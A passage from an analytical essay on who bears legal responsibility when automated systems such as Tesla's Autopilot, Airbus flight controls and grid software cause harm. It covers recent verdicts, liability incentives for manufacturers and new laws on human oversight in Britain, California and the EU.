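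In April 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The driver dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla in August 2025. That made Tesla liable for roughly $43 million of about $129 million in compensatory damages for the victims' losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge upheld the judgment in February 2026.

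The driver doesn't fit the definition of a moral crumple zone well. They could see the road whenever they looked up, and they had a foot on the accelerator, which overrides part of the automation. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have expected such lapses. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they said the car should also have had a limit on the roads where Autopilot could operate, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

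The Chamber, which supports Tesla, answers that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that Florida law judges a product by what was possible when the company made it. It adds that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and another car may then hit it from behind. This is a fair objection to the third technology, but a much weaker one to a camera that watches the driver or a limit on where Autopilot operates, since neither would make the car brake suddenly.

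The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July 2026 to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to strike the punitive damages or cap them at three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

Another brief relies directly on the driver's share of the blame. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), one of the group's lawyers argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because "the jury found the driver primarily responsible for the accident." That doesn't follow, because the driver's 67% measures their fault compared with Tesla's, and a company can behave very badly and still be less at fault than a driver who was looking for a phone.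 The group also claims that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. That would be a good reason to cancel the award if it were true, but the jury and the trial judge disagreed.

In September 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injuring his brother. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reports that a judge had let the family argue that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading." A company that requires supervision in its manual but advertises that customers barely need to supervise makes supervision worse, then benefits in court when customers fail at it. The settlement is confidential, so it doesn't reveal how much Tesla expected a jury to blame the driver.

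Tesla won two Autopilot jury trials in California in 2023, although Lambert writes that it lost badly the one time it did not settle a case like this. *Benavides* shows what a jury may do when the victims are bystanders and the lawyers have good evidence about the marketing, but it is a poor guide to the average case.

### Air France 447

In 2019, French investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, but an appeals court revived it in 2021. A trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023, finding errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On May 21, 2026, the Paris appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

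The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists what Airbus and Air France did wrong. Airbus did not give crews a message in the first seconds of the failure to explain it, although the court thought this would have let them react correctly. It had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall, and experts said the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It classified the failure of the speed sensors as "major" when "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to ground the plane, and it was slow to warn airlines. Air France had not trained its pilots for this situation and had given too little weight to incidents that its own crews reported in 2008 and 2009.

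Airbus had argued that only the pilots' errors caused the crash. The court rejected this and found that each of the companies' failings had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. The outcome was nearly the reverse of the one in Arizona, partly because the law differs. Since 2000, French law has required a serious fault to convict an individual who only indirectly caused a death, while ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company. French prosecutors therefore have less reason than American ones to look for a person whose fault is easy to explain.

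The judgment is good evidence that the companies withheld help the pilots needed, but it is less clear that the pilots bore no blame. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible," but only the companies were on trial. The pilots had died, so nobody could prosecute or defend them. The president of the victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots, and the French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed it in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) for not reducing the accident to "an isolated human error."

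The case also shows how slowly courts correct a first impression. The conviction took almost 17 years and may not last. Airbus says in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it will appeal to France's highest court because the judgment contradicts the earlier dismissal and acquittal. Air France also said it would appeal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the families told Reuters another full trial was possible. The same article puts the fines at a few minutes of either company's revenue, so any deterrent has to come from damage to their reputations.

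### Rules that put responsibility on a person

The American regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft also lets the pilot break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend the license of a pilot who misuses this authority. Pairing responsibility with authority works well for decisions such as whether to take off in bad weather. It works less well when the pilot has the authority to correct a failure but not the information needed to do so. The French court thought this was true of the pilots of Flight 447.

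The rule also doesn't settle who compensates passengers. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, an airline is liable for passengers' deaths up to a fixed amount regardless of fault. To avoid paying more, it must show that neither it nor its employees were negligent, or that somebody else was solely to blame. Blaming the pilots would therefore have cost Air France money. Airbus had more to gain from blaming them, because they weren't its employees.

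Manuals and terms of use serve a similar purpose for makers of automated products. Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible for staying alert and in control. In its terms for ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users to check the output for accuracy before relying on it. These documents can help a company prove in court that it gave a warning. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and neither the couple beside the road in Key Largo nor the nursing home resident had agreed to anything.

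Terms of use also can't make an impossible task possible. A manual could require the grid operator to check every building on a line before allowing a disconnection, but the operator would still have only ten seconds, so the company would only gain a rule that the operator couldn't follow.

The law of war sets a stricter test for control. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their "effective command and control" if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power. International courts have interpreted effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, so a commander's rank alone is not enough.

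The requirement developed partly in response to the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed in 1946 for atrocities by troops in the Philippines. American attacks had destroyed much of his ability to communicate with those troops. Two Supreme Court justices dissented, and one of them, Frank Murphy, objected that the Americans were blaming Yamashita for disorganization they had caused. His case may be the clearest example of the problem in legal history, although no machine was involved.

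Command responsibility doesn't apply directly to automated weapons, because it concerns crimes by subordinates, and a missile battery can't commit a crime. Its test would still be useful for veto windows. The grid operator's button worked, so a court applying the test would have to decide what the operator should have known and which measures were reasonable in ten seconds.

### When someone else pays for the losses

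Blaming a supervisor can also affect how safe the next system is. Suppose a company's automated system causes $10 million in losses a year. An improvement costing $2 million a year would cut the losses to $5 million. The improvement is clearly worth buying, since it prevents $5 million in harm for $2 million.

The company, however, will compare the cost with what it saves itself, which depends on the share of the losses it has to pay.

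| Share the company pays | Its losses now | Its losses after the improvement | Saving | Worth $2 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| 33% | $3.3 million | $1.65 million | $1.65 million | No |
| 40% | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| 100% | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |

If courts put 80% of the fault on supervisors and make each party pay only its own share, the company saves $1 million and declines the improvement. The public is then $3 million worse off each year. Nobody needs to have planned this, and each verdict might even be fair on its own facts. (The cost has to recur every year for this to work. If the company paid $2 million once for an improvement that lasted a decade, even a 20% share would make it worthwhile.)

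The second row uses Tesla's fault share in *Benavides*. A company in that position would decline the improvement if it owed only compensatory damages. Punitive damages change that result, because they bring the amount Tesla owes to about $243 million for a crash with $129 million in compensatory damages, or about 188% of the loss. A company that always paid 188% would spend up to $9.4 million a year to prevent $5 million in harm, which is wasteful.

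The Chamber gives a similar warning when it calls such verdicts an "innovation tax" that will make companies abandon life-saving features. A carmaker can't charge pedestrians for the accidents its braking system prevents, so if it has to pay more than the full cost of the accidents the system fails to prevent, it may sell less of a good product than the public needs. But companies don't pay for every loss, because some victims never sue and others settle cheaply. If companies paid in only about half of the cases where they should, paying 188% of the cost in those cases would be roughly right on average, but nobody has a reliable figure for that fraction.

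The attorneys general's fallback request would bring Tesla's total payment closer to the full loss than either keeping the punitive damages intact or removing them. If the punitive damages were capped at three times Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, Tesla would owe about $172 million in total, a third more than all the compensatory damages. If they were removed, Tesla would pay a third of the loss.

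### When the company pays anyway

In many lawsuits, shifting a dollar of blame to the supervisor does not save the company a dollar, although the example has so far assumed that it does.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that its employees negligently cause at work. If a court found the grid operator 80% at fault and the power company 20%, the company would normally owe the resident all of the damages. It could try to recover the money from the operator, but few employers do, and an operator doesn't have millions of dollars. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to buy the improvement.

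Vicarious liability can even give a company a reason to defend its operator, because the company pays if the operator was careless. If the operator did everything a reasonable person could in ten seconds, the resident's lawyers have to show instead that the company itself was negligent, for example in how the manager set the veto window. That may be easy here, but in a closer case the company would do best to argue that nobody was at fault.

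Joint and several liability has a similar effect between parties who don't employ each other. A victim can collect the full amount from any party at fault, which must then pursue the others for their shares. A company with 20% of the fault therefore pays everything if the supervisor has no money. The rule varies a great deal among American states. California applies it to medical bills and lost earnings but not to pain and suffering. Florida abolished it for most cases in 2006, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*.

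Together, these rules answer much of the worry about incentives. They also help identify when a supervisor really does shield a company from paying.

The clearest case is a supervisor who is also a customer. Tesla doesn't employ its drivers, so it isn't vicariously liable for them, and in a state like Florida it pays only for its own share of the fault. Carmakers are even better protected when the customer is also the victim. In California, a court reduces what injured drivers or their families can recover by the driver's share of the fault. In Florida, a 2023 law bars people from recovering anything if they were more than half to blame for their own injury. Under that law, an injured driver who was 67% at fault, the share the jury gave the driver in *Benavides*, would recover nothing from the carmaker for their own losses.

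A company that sells automated systems to other businesses is in a similar position. Vicarious liability makes the power company pay for its operator's carelessness, but it doesn't apply to the vendor that wrote the grid software. If the vendor recommended the ten-second window, a finding that the operator was careless helps the vendor at the power company's expense. Large customers can negotiate, and a sensible one would ask the vendor to cover such losses. Companies can also reduce their liability by hiring supervisors through contractors, since they usually aren't vicariously liable for independent contractors.

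Supervisors can also lose more than money. An employer can pay an employee's settlement but can't serve the employee's probation or take on the loss of a professional license or a good name. The Uber operator's plea did Uber no harm, while a trial of the company might have badly damaged its reputation. Elish's metaphor best fits these non-financial penalties on supervisors, which the economic argument tends to leave out because they don't appear in anyone's accounts as losses.

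### Four laws that move responsibility

Several recent laws change who answers for automated systems. They differ in how much they help the person supervising one.

| Law | Main change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Britain) | Protects users from prosecution for how an authorized car drives itself | Passed in May 2024; the government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027 |
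| AB 316 (California) | Stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault | Due in national law by December 9, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight | Originally due to apply in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay |

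Britain's act goes furthest in protecting individuals. When an authorized car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" who can't be guilty of offenses arising from how it drives, such as dangerous driving or running a red light. A company that vouches for the car answers to the regulator for its driving. The user is still responsible for other things, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

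The car may ask the user to take over, and the immunity normally ends when the time allowed for this runs out. The act limits how short the manufacturer can make that period. To be authorized, a car must give the user enough time to prepare and take control, and must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The time requirement restores something like the "plenty of time" in Sheridan and Verplank's original level 6.

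The immunity wouldn't have helped the Uber operator, though, because the act counts a car as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it so they can intervene immediately. Crumple zones are most likely where someone's job is to watch and step in, yet people in that position keep their full responsibility, as do drivers using Autopilot.

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. The law leaves other defenses in place, including the argument that another person was partly at fault. A company can therefore still blame the person supervising the software, and jurors may shift the software's share of the blame to a nearby human, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did. Because the law also covers people who used the AI, an operator sued personally might lose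 the same defense, but they could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they didn't cause it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes on the grounds that someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm, or exclude its liability by contract. If the grid software was defective, the resident could recover in full from its manufacturer even if the operator should have pressed Stop.

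This is close to the last row of the investment table, and it protects bystanders well. Customers get less protection, because courts may still reduce an injured person's compensation for their own fault, so a driver hurt while supervising a car could lose part or all of it. The directive covers only products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, so courts will apply the older rules to existing systems for years.

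Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns design rather than compensation. Providers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must allow overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to ensure overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. The grid software would probably count as high-risk, because the act's list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity.

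The article sets no minimum time for intervening, so a company could claim that a Stop button is enough to comply. A regulator could reply that nobody can *effectively* oversee a decision that takes minutes to check but goes ahead after ten seconds. The regulator would have the better argument, but companies have some room to rely on the button until a court or an official standard settles the matter. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

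Article 14 doesn't entitle a victim to compensation, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. But under the Product Liability Directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If courts treat Article 14 as such a requirement, too short a veto window could become evidence against the manufacturer instead of the operator.

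Some legislators want to protect manufacturers instead. A Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### Would protected supervisors stop paying attention?

One objection to immunity is that people who can't be blamed may stop watching, but the experiments on accountability give this only mixed support. Fear of prosecution didn't keep the Uber operator's eyes on the road, though it may have kept other operators attentive.

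In the investment example, the total cost is $10 million a year when the company pays 20% of the losses and declines the improvement. When it pays all the losses and buys the improvement, the total is $7 million, made up of $5 million in losses and $2 million for the improvement. If also protecting the supervisors made them less careful, the change would still be worthwhile unless their carelessness added more than $3 million a year in losses. That seems unlikely when they have ten seconds for a check that takes minutes, because they weren't preventing much to begin with. A driver with a clear view and a working brake prevents a lot more, so immunity would be much riskier there.

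Britain's act largely avoids the problem by giving immunity only where the car doesn't rely on the user's vigilance. A law for people who have to watch the system would need to be narrower. It could protect those who made reasonable use of the time and information they had, and leave the others open to discipline or prosecution. The grid operator would probably qualify, but someone streaming a television show would not.

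Making the company pay all the damages also doesn't require anyone to excuse the supervisor. Damages are a fixed sum, so the more a court takes from one party, the less it can take from another. Discipline isn't divided this way, and a company that owes the victim the full sum can still fire an operator who was watching television. The operator's fear of being fired is the same whichever of them the court orders to pay.
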